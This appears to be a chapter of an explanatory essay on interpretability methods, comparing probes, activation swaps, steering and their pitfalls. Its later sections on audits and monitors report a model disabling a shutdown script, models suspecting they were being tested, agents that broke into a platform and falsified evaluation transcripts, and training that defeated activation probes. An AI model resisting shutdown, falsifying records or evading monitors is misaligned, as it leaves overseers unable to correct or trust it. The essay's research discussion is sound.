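Huang and Chang (2025) compare probes and swaps directly in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*. They trained a 12-layer vision transformer to count black squares and rectangles in an image, and it learned to count from 1 to 10 without errors. The network divides the image into patches and computes a vector for each patch, plus one for a *CLS token*, which gathers information from the whole image and determines the answer.

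At each layer, they trained linear probes to read the total count from a patch that contained an object, from an empty patch, and from the CLS token. They also copied activations between pairs of images that differed in the number of objects. The results were:

| Layers | Object patch, probe | Object patch, swap | CLS token, probe | CLS token, swap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | Low accuracy | Changes the answer | Low accuracy | No effect |
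| Middle | Rising, but imprecise | Changes the answer | Above 90% | No effect |
| Final | Above 90% | No effect | High accuracy | Changes the answer |

The two methods agree on the CLS token in the early layers, where neither finds the count, and in the final layers, where both do, but they disagree everywhere else.

The disagreement in the early layers arises because copying an object patch onto an empty one adds an object to the image, so the answer should go up even though a single patch does not yet contain the total. The result in the middle layers is more surprising. Two images contained the same square, and one of them also contained a rectangle. Copying the square's activations from the image with two objects into the image with one changed the answer from 1 to 2. The square's patch showed the same thing in both images, so its activations must have carried information about the rest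 of the image.

Huang and Chang conclude that these patches influence the answer even though probes can only weakly decode the count from them. Part of the mismatch may arise because the probes had to choose between ten possible counts, while the swap only had to turn a 1 into a 2. Their further tests suggest that the information is rough. When they copied the rectangle's activations from an image with three objects into an image with only the rectangle, the answer rose to 2 but never to 3.

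An object patch in the final layers is a clear example of information that the model encodes but does not use. The count is easy to read there, but replacing it does not change the answer, presumably because the CLS token no longer takes information from the patches. The CLS token in the middle layers is a less certain example. Replacing that token alone does not change the answer either, but the network might still use the information in it, because the object patches keep the original count and later layers may write it into the token again. All of these results come from one trained network, tested on 20 pairs of images.

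### Being steerable by a feature

Steering can also change a model's output predictably, but the vector it adds to the activations need not resemble any change that occurs when the model runs normally. Geiger and colleagues point out that a successful interchange intervention shows a way to control the model, but not necessarily how the model reasons.

Suppose the restaurant network has a third coordinate, *d*, which is 0 for every review, and the network outputs *a* + 2*d*. Because *d* is always 0, the network still copies *a*. Adding 0.5 to *d* raises the output by 1, enough to turn a negative verdict positive. Someone could steer every verdict this way, although *d* has never affected one. An interchange intervention on *d* would have no effect, since *d* is 0 in both the source and the base.

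A learned direction can change the output through the same unused route during a swap. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, call a coordinate like *d* *dormant*, meaning that it could change the output but does not vary with the concept. The coordinate *b* is *causally disconnected*, because it varies with the concept but cannot change the output. A researcher might swap the value along the direction that points equally along *b* and *d*. If the source review praises the service and the base review praises nothing, the formula for a one-dimensional swap sets both *b* and *d* to 0.5, and the output rises from 0 to 1. If the source does not praise the service and the base praises everything, *d* becomes −0.5 and the output falls from 1 to 0. On the 90 reviews where food and service agree, the output after a swap always equals the source's value for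 service, so the researcher could easily conclude that the network copies service.

Swapping *b* and *d* together changes nothing, which reveals the mistake. In *Whose Effect Is It?*, Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026) recommend using such a swap of the whole state as a reference. They prove that, to a first approximation, the effects of swapping perpendicular parts of a state add up to the effect of swapping all of it. In the example, swapping along the misleading direction raises the output by 1 and swapping along the perpendicular direction lowers it by 1, so the total is 0.

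In experiments, replacing the value along a direction chosen by DAS often had a larger effect than replacing the whole state. In one small language model judging film reviews, doing this just before the output moved the answer three times as far as replacing the whole state there. Changing only the training objective, so that it no longer rewarded ever larger effects, removed most of the excess. A larger effect from a learned direction is therefore not in itself stronger evidence that the model uses that direction.

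In *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (October 2026), Jung, Kim and colleagues tested probing and steering on the same concept. Four open-weight models wrote 2,000 stories, and another language model divided the stories into events and labelled each by type, such as "social" for an event that changed a relationship between characters. Probes on the activations at the end of one event could predict the types of at least the next four events, but they did better than predictions from the text alone only for the first of these.

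The researchers then took the probe direction for "the next event is social" and added it to, or subtracted it from, the activations throughout new stories. In OLMo, a model from the Allen Institute for AI, adding the direction at a strength of 16 raised the share of social events by 17 percentage points, and subtracting it lowered the share by 24. In Google's Gemma, both adding and subtracting the direction reduced the share at high strengths, and much of the text degenerated. This happened even though the probes had predicted event types better in Gemma than in OLMo.

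Jung and colleagues say that even the success in OLMo does not show that the model uses this direction when it writes normally. A strength of 16 means 16 standard deviations of the variation they had measured along the direction, far more than the model would normally produce. They also applied the steering at every word, and it changed the shares of other types of event. Gemma may still use the information even though steering failed there, because another layer or another way of steering might have worked. Copying this part of the activations from one story to another at the end of an event would be a better test of use, since the copied value would be one the model had computed.

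Steering is more convincing if it works only where the feature is normally active. For the "rabbit" couplet, Lindsey and colleagues found that Claude Haiku 3.5 had features for possible rhymes at the line break. They suppressed the "rabbit" and "habit" features there and activated the "green" features, which changed the probability of the final word. The same intervention had no effect at any other position they tried. If the "green" features made "green" more likely wherever someone added them, steering closer to the end of the line should have worked too.

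## Checking that the intervention tested what it was meant to test

Erasure can mislead by removing too little or too much, and other interventions can go wrong in similar ways. These errors are rarely visible in the model's output, so a causal test usually needs a second measurement to check the edit itself.

### Completeness and selectivity

Canby, Davies and colleagues (2024), in *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?*, measure how well an edit hits its target. *Completeness* is how fully the edit changes the target concept, and *selectivity* is how far it leaves other concepts alone. (Hewitt and Liang use "selectivity" for something different, a probe's advantage on real labels over random ones.)

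Both scores come from *validation probes*, which read the activations before and after the edit. These must be separate from any probe that guided the edit, because an edit designed to change one probe's prediction will succeed on that probe. Canby and colleagues train the two kinds of probe on different sentences. They also choose the validation sentences so that the target concept doesn't correlate with the other concept they measure.

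For an edit that gives a concept a new value, the scores are

completeness = 1 − δ(P_after, P_goal)

selectivity = 1 − δ(Q_after, Q_before) / m

where P is the validation probe's prediction for the target concept and Q is its prediction for another concept. The distance δ is half the sum of the absolute differences between two sets of probabilities, and m is the largest distance possible. The goal is a probability of 1 for the new value. For erasure, the goal is an equal probability for every value, and the distance is rescaled so that the lowest possible score is still 0.

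*Reliability* is the harmonic mean of completeness (C) and selectivity (S), 2CS / (C + S). Suppose an edit is meant to make a singular subject plural, and afterwards the validation probe gives "plural" a probability of 0.9, so completeness is 0.9. If selectivity is 0.3, reliability is 0.54 / 1.2 = 0.45, whereas the ordinary average would be 0.6. The harmonic mean stays close to the lower score, so an edit that changes everything or nothing has low reliability.

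Canby and colleagues tested six methods on BERT, which had to choose the verb in sentences like "The boy with the keys ___ the door". The target concept was whether the subject ("boy") is singular or plural. The other concept was the number of the noun just before the verb ("keys"), which should not affect the answer. These are the results for the last layer, with each method at its most reliable setting:

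| Method | How it edits the activations | Completeness | Selectivity | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlterRep | Pushes them across a linear probe's boundary | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.83 |
| FGSM | Adjusts them to change a non-linear probe's prediction | 0.89 | 0.40 | 0.55 |
| AutoAttack | Same | 0.84 | 0.37 | 0.51 |
| PGD | Same | 0.73 | 0.39 | 0.51 |
| Nullspace projection | Erases linear information | 0.33 | 0.78 | 0.46 |
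| RLACE | Same | 0.30 | 0.78 | 0.43 |

No method was reliable in every layer. AlterRep was best in the last three of BERT's twelve layers, but the three non-linear methods were better in the first nine.

AlterRep and nullspace projection used the same probes, so the large gap between them comes from what they do with the probes' directions. Canby and colleagues conclude that erasure is a poor basis for causal tests, but their own explanation makes me less sure. Every English noun is singular or plural, so no sentence would produce the "erased" activations, and the validation probes weren't trained on anything like them. A probe won't necessarily give 50/50 predictions on unfamiliar vectors, so some of the shortfall in completeness may come from the probe. Completeness also fails to detect an edit that goes too far, because an activation pushed well beyond those of any plural sentence would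 still get a perfect score.

In *Inference Time Causal Probing in LLMs* (May 2026), Khorasani, Salehkaleybar and colleagues applied these measures to Llama-3-8B-Instruct on the same kind of sentences. Their own method, HDMI, had a reliability of 0.87, compared with 0.77 for AlterRep, 0.47 for PGD and 0.42 for FGSM. An editing method needs to be checked again on each new model, because its reliability can change. On the much smaller Pythia-70M, HDMI scored 0.89, but AlterRep fell to 0.49 because its selectivity halved.

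HDMI moves the activations, without using a probe, in the direction that most raises the score of the desired verb relative to the original one. It is good at controlling the output but is a weak test of whether the model uses a feature, because it picks the direction for its effect on the verb. It could push a model from "locks" to "lock" even if the model had never based its choice on the subject.

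A single reliability score also doesn't show which kind of mistake to expect. If an edit leaves the output unchanged, we need high completeness before concluding that the model ignores the concept. If the output changes, we need high selectivity before concluding that the concept caused the change. Even then, selectivity covers only the concepts that someone measured. An edit could preserve the number of "keys" but alter the tense, and we would miss this if we hadn't measured tense.

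### Backup routes

A complete and selective edit can still miss a feature that the model uses. Suppose a network stores praise for the food in a coordinate *a*, keeps a copy in *c*, and outputs 1 if either is 1:

| Review | Normal output | *a* set to 0 | *c* set to 0 | Both set to 0 | *a* set to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Praises the food | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Does not praise it | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

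Setting *a* to 0 never changes the output, so a researcher who tried only this would conclude that the network ignores *a*. Setting *a* to 1 on a review that doesn't praise the food does change the output. A test should therefore change the feature in both directions. Removing likely copies together also reveals the dependence, and probes can help find them. Rewriting the review would work too, because it changes *a* and *c* at once.

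Language models do compensate in this way. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* cites McGrath and colleagues (2023), who found that removing components that had seemed important could leave a model's behaviour unchanged because other routes were enough to produce it. They named this the "hydra effect". According to Makelov and colleagues, some of these backups become active only when an earlier component is missing, an effect also called *self-repair*.

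A dormant backup requires a different check. Researchers can record the later components' outputs in an ordinary run, then hold them at those values while removing the earlier component. The later components can't respond to the removal, so any change in the model's output is a direct effect of removing the earlier component. This would not help with *c*, which was already 1 in the ordinary run.

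### Words that the model could have done without

A similar mistake can occur when researchers explain a prediction by searching for the smallest set of words that preserves it. Suppose a network processes a review from left to right, classifies it as positive at the first word of praise, and ignores the rest. The review contains "superb" and, later, "delicious". Deleting "superb" doesn't change the output, because the network then classifies the review as positive at "delicious". The search might therefore discard "superb" and present "delicious" as the explanation, although "delicious" did not affect the original prediction.

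This is *hindsight bias*. Deleting "superb" and rerunning the network shows that it can produce the same output without the word, but not that it didn't use the word in the original run. An explanation that changes with the order in which the search deletes words may have this problem. To check which word the network used, we can delete "superb" while holding the network's response to "delicious" as it was in the original run, when the network didn't use "delicious". The output then changes, whereas deleting "delicious" while holding the response to "superb" fixed has no effect.

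### States that the model never reaches by itself

A copy can also make a feature's effect look too large. Suppose the output is *a* + 5(*a* − *c*)², where *c* is again a copy of *a*. On every real review the two are equal, so the output is *a*. If we change *a* from 1 to 0 and leave *c* at 1, the output jumps to 5. If we change both to 0, the output falls to 0. The jump to 5 comes from a mismatch between *a* and *c* that never occurs on real reviews, so it does not measure how much the network relies on *a*.

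Language models can be just as sensitive to unfamiliar states. A model normally receives the vector of one word at a time, so a weighted average of the vectors for all the words it might produce next is unfamiliar, even though each vector in it is familiar. Khorasani and colleagues report that a model given such averages quickly stops producing fluent text, even if nobody edits its activations.

An intervention may have broken the model if the output is neither the original answer nor the one the hypothesis predicts, or if performance on unrelated tasks gets worse. Random edits of the same size show how much harm any disturbance would do. Copying in values that the model computed on another input avoids the most extreme states, but the result may still be a state the model wouldn't normally produce, because it combines part of one activation vector with the rest of another. In an illustration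 by Makelov and colleagues, the combined vector is at right angles to both of the vectors it came from.

### Patching along a dormant direction

An unnatural state can also produce exactly the output that a false hypothesis predicts. In the earlier example of a dormant coordinate, swapping along a mixture of an idle direction and a dormant one made a network appear to use service. A search that rewards changes in the output, as DAS does, can easily find such a mixture.

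Makelov and colleagues expect these mixtures to be common in a transformer's MLP layers, which expand a vector and then compress it again. The compression ignores many directions in the expanded vector, so there are many idle directions that a search could combine with a dormant one. In GPT-2, they used sentences in which Mary and John go to a store and John gives something to someone, so the next word should be "Mary". DAS found a direction that seemed to store the order of the names, in a layer that earlier work had judged almost irrelevant to the task. They suggest that the same mechanism explains why people can edit a fact in a model by changing weights that don't appear to store it.

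To check a direction, they remove the part of it that the next set of weights ignores, then repeat the swap. If most of the effect disappears, they consider the direction an illusion. They also found a direction that encodes the order of the names. It lies in the residual stream, which carries information between layers, and they confirmed its role with further experiments. They consider patching in the residual stream less prone to illusions.

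Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, object that this check can reject a genuine feature. They use Makelov and colleagues' own toy network, which turns an input x into the hidden state (x, 0, x) and outputs twice the second coordinate plus the third. The third coordinate therefore carries the signal, the first has no effect, and the second is dormant. The table shows the output after swaps from an input of 5 into an input of 1. I have added the second row and the last column:

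| Direction swapped | Whole direction | Without the ignored part | Same, rescaled to length 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Third coordinate (genuine) | 5 | 1.8 | 5 |
| Equal mix of first and second (misleading) | 5 | 2.6 | 5 |

Removing the ignored part from the genuine direction reduces the output from 5 to 1.8, so the genuine direction fails the check. Wu and colleagues mention that the original code also rescales what remains to length 1. They expect this to make the drop larger, but it eliminates the drop. The misleading direction then passes too. Neither version of the check separates the two directions, so their broader criticism holds. However, the toy network has only one output, so only one direction can survive the removal. The check may be more informative in a real layer, which has many outputs.

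Wu and colleagues also reject the word "illusion". The inputs determine the directions in which activations vary, and there is no reason to expect these to exclude directions that later weights ignore. They see the mixtures as facts about how networks distribute information. They point out that swaps along the supposedly illusory directions in GPT-2's MLP layers produced the predicted name at most 4.2% of the time, although the model gets 91.6% of these sentences right. Makelov and colleagues had instead measured how far the swap narrowed the gap between the two names' scores.

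I agree that 4.2% is weak evidence that these directions can control a model's answers. But in the toy network, a perfect swap is possible along a direction that plays no part in an ordinary run, so even a perfect swap would not justify saying that the model gave an answer *because of* that direction.

### Linking two unrelated features

In November 2026, Sutter, Yao and colleagues presented stronger evidence in *Parasite Features*. They looked for a feature that no competent model should have, one that makes a verb plural when the subject is a woman, as in "The woman next to the counter are". They nevertheless found a feature in Pythia-1B with strong effects of this kind. It linked a direction that separates male from female subjects to another that controls whether the verb is singular or plural. They call such a combination a *parasite feature*.

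Ordinary DAS only rotates the activations, but this search could also stretch and skew two of the rotated dimensions. Rotation alone gave weaker and less consistent results. Sutter, Yao and colleagues prove that an invertible linear map can link two directions like these whenever one separates the inputs cleanly enough and the other reliably controls the output. They prove a similar result for rotations under stricter conditions.

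Unlike the feature for female subjects and plural verbs, the paper's other main example is plausible. Llama 3.1 8B gets over 99% of two-digit additions right, and a benchmark for interpretability methods suggests that a model might do this by storing whether to carry a one. If so, copying "no carry" from 18 + 11 into 27 + 64 should change the answer from 91 to 81. Searches using rotations had failed to find a feature that does this, but the more flexible search found one.

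Two further tests counted against it:

- **Mapping the answers.** The researchers moved activations to points all over the two-dimensional plane that the search had found, and recorded the model's answers. Sums with and without a carry were separated along one diagonal, but the answer changed along the other. When they did the same for a feature that the model does use, the number of a verb's subject, singular and plural sentences each lay in the region that produces their own verb form.
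- **Deleting the plane.** Without it, the model still got 98.8% of sums right, compared with 99.1% before. Deleting random planes also left accuracy at about 99.1%. The plane is therefore nearly irrelevant to ordinary addition, although Sutter, Yao and colleagues acknowledge that a backup could have hidden part of its role.

Checking whether the edited state looks natural might not have caught this. The direction that controls the output can be active in ordinary runs, so an edited state may resemble one the model reaches on other inputs. A better safeguard is to run the same search on a hypothesis that is almost certainly false, such as the one about women and plural verbs. The resulting score shows how well the search can do when there is no real feature to find.

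### When almost any algorithm fits

The problem gets worse when the search allows more kinds of mapping. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) allow any invertible function, including non-linear ones. They prove that, under certain conditions, if a network and an algorithm both solve a task, there is a mapping under which the algorithm passes every interchange test. The main conditions are that different inputs always produce different activations, and that each layer has some activation vector for every possible output. Nikolaou and colleagues' theorem suggests that standard transformers meet the first condition.

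A mapping with this much freedom can act as a lookup table. Since the activations identify the input, the mapping can identify which two inputs a swapped state came from and send that state to an activation vector for which the network gives the algorithm's answer. The network then passes the test even though the mapping, rather than the network, carried out the algorithm.

Sutter, Minder and colleagues also showed that such mappings can be learned in practice. They used Pythia models and sentences like the one about Mary and John, with an algorithm that tracks the order of the names. A non-linear mapping reached 100% interchange accuracy on models with random weights, and it also fitted the algorithm to trained models too small to solve the task. On the earlier task of comparing two pairs of objects, linear mappings worked much less well in the third layer than in the first two. Non-linear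 mappings worked almost perfectly in all three, so the test could no longer show where the network does the comparison.

Two restrictions make the test more informative. The first is to allow only linear mappings. In the largest Pythia model that Sutter, Minder and colleagues tested, a linear mapping's accuracy rose roughly as the model learned the task, whereas the most flexible mapping was nearly perfect from the start. They find this intuitively convincing but say they cannot justify it formally. Linear mappings also sometimes scored higher than the model itself, so the mappings may have learned some of the task too.

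The other restriction is to test the mapping on inputs unlike those used to find it. When the test sentences contained only new names, the non-linear mapping failed. The theorem guarantees that a perfect mapping exists, but not that anyone can learn it from limited data, so testing on new kinds of input is an easy way to detect a mapping that has memorised its examples.

Allowing only linear mappings makes sense if models store concepts linearly. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) reports that no large pretrained language model is known to store a causal variable non-linearly, though small recurrent networks can. Canby and colleagues found that non-linear edits were more reliable than linear ones in most of BERT's layers, which is some reason to doubt that storage is always linear. The parasite features also show that a linear mapping can be misleading.

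Several explanations can fit even when the mapping is simple. *Small foundational puzzle for causal theories of mechanistic interpretability* describes a model with two inputs that are always equal, only one of which affects the output. An algorithm that uses the wrong input still counts as a valid causal abstraction of the model, because no permitted input distinguishes the algorithm from the model. One commenter suggests that the explanation should state that it applies only when the two inputs are equal. The author replies that this would make its predictions correct without making it a good account of the mechanism. Backup routes cause a similar problem. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* points out that if either of two routes is enough, an explanation that includes only one can pass the usual tests, whichever one it is.

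Joshi and colleagues compare this to telling apart two iron filings, one of which is magnetised. Looking at them or weighing them won't reveal the difference, but a magnet will. Researchers likewise need an intervention for which the competing explanations predict different outputs. Until they find one, they can claim only what those explanations have in common.

### Comparing the result with random networks

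Untrained copies of a network are a useful baseline for causal tests as well as for probes. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* turns the comparison into a statistical test:

1. Apply the method to the trained network and record a score, such as interchange accuracy.
2. Give the same architecture random weights, apply the whole method again, including any search, and record the new score. Do this B times.
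3. Count the random networks that score at least as high as the trained one. If there are k of them, the p-value is (1 + k) / (B + 1).

With 20 random networks, the lowest possible p-value is 1/21, or 0.048. In the non-linear experiment on Pythia, where networks with random weights reached 100%, the p-value would be 1 no matter how well the trained model did.

The paper demonstrates the test only on probes. Probes for the sentiment of film reviews did better than chance at every layer of BERT, but they were not significantly better at any layer than probes on 20 random copies of BERT. Probes for parts of speech passed the test only in the middle layers.

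Researchers who test many layers and report the best one need to correct for the number of tests, a step missing from the dead-salmon scan. One way is to divide the usual threshold of 0.05 by the number of layers. For 12 layers this gives 0.0042, which takes at least 239 random networks to reach. Comparing the trained network's best layer with the best layer of each random network requires fewer, and 20 can be enough.

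The paper calls the random-network test a very low bar. A random network has none of what the model learned, so a trained network might pass because of some learned structure other than the proposed feature. The parasite feature for gender would probably pass, because it relies on a direction that controls verbs, which a random network is unlikely to have. Catching it requires testing a false hypothesis on the trained network itself.

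## When a correlation is enough

A convincing causal test takes a lot of work. Researchers have to check what their edit changed, look for backup routes, and ideally run the same search on a hypothesis that is almost certainly false. Often this work is unnecessary, because a correlation can be enough for detecting something from a model's activations or deciding what to study next.

In the restaurant network, coordinate *b* is 1 exactly when a review praises the service, but it has no effect on the output. Someone who wants to find the reviews that praise the service should still read *b*. If they insisted on a coordinate that affects the output, they would have to read *a*, which correctly indicates whether a review praises the service for only 90 of the 100 reviews.

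Causal tests also take more work per claim. Joshi and colleagues, who want researchers to state interpretability claims in causal terms, acknowledge that interventions require many experiments and people to label the outputs. Tiwari and colleagues studied a truth probe using an autoencoder with 16,384 features and a test set of 1,600 statements. Switching off each feature in turn for every statement would take about 26 million runs of the model, while recording the activations for a probe takes one run per statement. They used measures that required less computation, including the probe's weights, to choose which groups of features to remove.

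### The pragmatic position

In December 2025, Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team published *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, which defends working without a full explanation. The team had been trying to reverse-engineer networks completely, but now judges research by whether it helps with practical problems in making advanced AI safe. The team writes, "We do not need to achieve deep understanding to do impactful work."

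The team wants researchers to measure their progress on a *proxy task*, an objective test that stands in for a goal they can't study directly, such as detecting deception in future models. Success on the task should make them more confident that they've made progress on the real goal. The team also recommends trying simple methods first, such as probes or reading the model's written reasoning, and developing complicated ones only if those fail.

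This view came partly from the team's own work on sparse autoencoders. The team spent much of 2024 trying to make autoencoders rebuild activations more accurately from fewer features, then found it hard to judge how useful the improvements were. Practical tasks were more informative. The researchers had expected probes built on a few autoencoder features to work better than other probes on new kinds of data, but this was mostly wrong.

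The autoencoders were more useful for finding things that nobody had thought to look for. Researchers studying why models make up facts came across features that seemed to show whether a model knew anything about the person or thing in the prompt. That was only a correlation, but it gave them something to test. When they steered with these features, models invented answers instead of saying "I don't know", or said "I don't know" to simple questions.

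The pragmatic position still has a place for causal evidence. The team recommends exploring freely for a limited time (its own target is two weeks) and then testing the result, for instance by predicting what an intervention will do. But it objects to making interventions on a model's internals the standard that all other evidence has to meet. It no longer thinks that studying a model's internals is inherently more rigorous than studying its behaviour, and it says that self-repair makes the results of interventions hard to interpret.

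In one of its examples, Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down before it finished a set of maths problems. The researchers did not examine the model's activations, but its written reasoning suggested that it was confused because it could not both finish the problems and allow the shutdown. When they told it that shutdown took priority over everything else, it always complied. This was a causal test of the prompt, not of the activations. It shows that the wording of the instructions mattered, although a model that preferred to keep running might also obey a clearer order.

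In a companion post, Google DeepMind says it also wants to determine rigorously why a model took a harmful action. A correlation would not be enough for that.

### Audits and monitors at AI companies

The team's main example of useful work without deep understanding comes from Anthropic's tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model misbehaved in none of 100 scenarios designed to tempt it, but in more than 80 of them it said it suspected a test. *Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026) describes how Anthropic's researchers then looked for directions in the activations that might carry this suspicion. They found some by comparing just two sentences, one calling the scenario fictional and the other calling it real. When they steered the model away from these directions, it mentioned tests less often. It misbehaved in 0% to 5% of scenarios in most settings, and in up to 8% or 9% with some directions.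 Steering with random directions had neither effect.

Google DeepMind concludes that the original tests measured the model's awareness of being tested. Anthropic's researchers were more cautious. They thought that recognising a test mostly reminded the model of its principles, and even the worst steered version did no worse than the previous model, at about 11%. Steering along some directions also stopped the model from mentioning tests without making it misbehave. So it is hard to say that Sonnet had behaved well *because* it recognised the tests. But the auditors mainly needed to know whether they could trust the score of zero, and the steering showed that they could not.

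A monitor runs continuously and has to raise an alarm when something may be wrong. It can read what a model writes, but the model can edit that text. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The outside investigators relied mainly on about 1,300 transcripts, and found that the agents had successfully falsified parts of roughly 7% of the transcripts the investigators evaluated. Henry argues that this falsification is a reason to read activations as well, since a model has to represent a concept before it can act on it.

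Models are also writing out less of their reasoning. Lindsey (2026), writing for Anthropic's interpretability team in *Interpretability team priorities update*, says that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. This trend is one reason Anthropic's team has turned from a long-term effort to understand networks fully to safety work that could bring benefits within 6 to 18 months. Lindsey adds that the trend makes it more urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy monitors that read activations directly.

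Anthropic used natural language autoencoders, which translate activations into text, to audit Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked the findings by independent methods. On a benchmark in which AI agents investigate a deliberately misaligned model, agents with these tools did better than those without them, and could succeed even without seeing the model's training data.

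It is unclear how accurate monitors that read activations are in everyday use. *Technical primer* (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute, says many monitoring techniques are new and their effectiveness and limits are still poorly understood. Accuracy on a balanced test set would not be enough to tell, because harmful behaviour is rare in everyday use. Suppose 100 out of a million conversations are harmful, and a probe catches 90% of these while wrongly flagging 1% of the rest. It will flag 90 harmful conversations and 9,999 harmless ones. The probe could still be very useful if a slower, more careful system checks everything it flags, but its flags alone would be a terrible basis for banning users.

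A weak monitor can also be worth having alongside a better one. Henry quotes Neel Nanda, one of the DeepMind researchers, who says a method adds value "so long as it has some signal and is de-correlated". Suppose a monitor of written reasoning misses 20 of 100 harmful actions, and a probe misses 50. If their mistakes are unrelated, the two together will miss about 10. If the probe misses all 20 that the other monitor misses, it adds nothing. The benefit of combining them depends on how their errors correlate, and neither has to explain the model's behaviour.

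But whether the model uses a feature can matter if someone is trying to defeat the monitor. If the model doesn't need the feature that a probe reads, training could remove that feature without removing the behaviour. Henry cites work by Bailey and colleagues that reduced a probe's detection rate to zero, though only with access to the probe or control over the model's training.

A probe's reading can be only loosely tied to a model's behaviour, as the truth probe on Gemma shows. When Tiwari and colleagues removed features that only the probe weighted heavily, its reading shifted by 24%. When they removed features that ranked high for both the probe and the model's output, the reading shifted by only 5%, but at least twice as many answers changed.

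### A probe with perfect accuracy

A correlation can also fail without anyone trying to break it. For example, someone who used *a* to detect good service would be right only half the time in a city where good food and good service were unrelated.

It may not be obvious which correlation a probe depends on. Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode*, tested whether the open model Qwen3-14B has distinct representations for three kinds of reasoning. They took questions from three benchmarks:

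- LogiQA 2.0, for deductive reasoning (working out what follows from given facts)
- ARC-Challenge, for inductive reasoning (generalising from examples)
- αNLI, for abductive reasoning (finding the best explanation)

Linear probes at layer 32 of 40 told the three apart with 100% accuracy on held-out questions. But the benchmarks differ in format as well as in reasoning, so the researchers removed from the activations whatever they could predict from the question's source, the number of answer options and the length of the response. The probes' accuracy then fell to chance, and the researchers concluded that format entirely accounted for the separation.

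That conclusion is too strong for this test alone. Each kind of reasoning came from a single benchmark, so knowing a question's source is the same as knowing its label. Removing everything that the source predicts makes the average activations equal for all three labels, and by the theorem behind LEACE, a linear probe then can't achieve a lower average loss than a constant guess. The probe would have failed in this way even if the model represented the three kinds of reasoning differently. The test does show that these data can't distinguish reasoning from format, so even a perfect score is no evidence that the probe detects reasoning.

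Two other results make the researchers' interpretation more plausible. First, the model's reasoning looked similar on all three benchmarks. When it was matched to one of the three kinds of reasoning, the result agreed with the benchmark's label 42.5% of the time, compared with 33.3% for guessing. Second, steering with the probed directions showed no clear link to the kind of reasoning (p = 0.286). The test used 20 random directions as controls, and it would give this p-value if five of them had at least as large an effect as the probed directions.

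One could settle this by writing all three kinds of question in the same format and checking whether the original probe still works. Henry proposes testing any monitor in a similar way, by checking whether a concept's direction still works when the prompt or the task changes. In 2021, researchers found a neuron in BERT that seemed to encode a simple concept, but the pattern did not hold on another dataset.

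### What the pragmatic position leaves open

Joshi and colleagues object that success on a proxy task is informative only if it rules out explanations that would also succeed on the proxy but fail on the real goal. For example, a perfect score on the three benchmarks does not rule out a probe that only detects the format. The pragmatists at Google DeepMind also warn that a lie detector that only catches explicit admissions, such as "I should lie now", could do very well on a benchmark but miss strategic deception. Their remedy is to keep looking for ways the proxy might differ from the goal, and to test on different data.

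This remedy works when someone can collect the different data. A bank that wants to use a detector in a new country can measure its accuracy there without knowing why it works. The objection is much stronger when the goal concerns future models. Nobody can test those yet, so people can only reason about which conditions the result depends on.

Causal evidence doesn't automatically provide that argument, because interventions can stop working on new data too. Joshi and colleagues cite steering vectors that became unreliable on unfamiliar inputs, edits to a model's knowledge that failed when someone paraphrased the question, and circuits that broke down when the data changed. So their complaint applies to causal results as well as to probes, and their proposal covers both. They want researchers to state three things about a claim:

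1. **The quantity claimed**, which they call the *estimand*. For a probe, this is how well a classifier of a given kind can recover a concept. For an intervention, it might be the average change in the probability of refusing a request.
2. **The interventions allowed**, or the *intervention class*. Replacing activations with values from other inputs and adding a large vector to them are different interventions, and can have different effects.
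3. **The explanations left undistinguished**, or the *equivalence class*. These are all the hypotheses that would have produced the same evidence.

How small the third group has to be depends on the purpose. Joshi and colleagues consider it enough to know the features up to an *affine* transformation, which can stretch, mix and shift them, when the purpose is to sort inputs into two classes. A linear classifier can undo the mixing by adjusting its weights. Steering a concept requires knowing which group of dimensions carries it, and editing one piece of knowledge without changing related ones requires identifying the individual features. Their framework therefore gives some support to the view that a detector requires less knowledge of the features than an explanation does.

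The table applies the proposal to three common claims, using the checks from the earlier experiments:

| Claim | Evidence it needs | Uses it supports |
|---|---|---|
| "X is decodable here" | A probe that beats guessing and suitable controls on new data, including data where X no longer goes with the format or other likely shortcuts | Detecting X, checking for sensitive information, choosing hypotheses to test |
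| "Changing X changes the output" | An intervention that changes X and leaves other relevant concepts alone, compared with random edits of the same size | Steering the model, predicting the effect of similar changes, finding out what the model is sensitive to |
| "X is why this output occurred" | For this input, evidence that the output would have been different if X had been different and the rest had stayed the same, with a check for backup routes | Explaining a decision to the person it affects, investigating an incident |

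The claims correspond roughly to Pearl's three levels, but the last, the counterfactual claim, is not more general than the others. If we find that an edit would have made a chatbot refuse one particular request, we have learned only about that request. Joshi and colleagues point out that extending the claim to other inputs requires a model of how the system works.

### An example with a loan model

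Suppose a bank uses a network to approve or reject loan applications, and an auditor claims that "the model rejects people because they are self-employed". The auditor's evidence is that the model rejects 40% of self-employed applicants but only 20% of employees, and that a linear probe at layer 12 can tell the two groups apart with 94% accuracy on new applications, where guessing would give 50%.

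At most, the probe result supports the claim that employment status is decodable at layer 12, and even that claim needs another check. Self-employed people usually attach tax returns, while employees attach payslips, so the probe may have learned to recognise the documents. The auditor therefore finds 200 applications in which self-employed people attached payslips and employees attached tax returns. A probe that recognised only documents would get nearly all of these wrong. This probe gets 156 right, or 78%, so it does detect employment status, though the documents seem to have helped.

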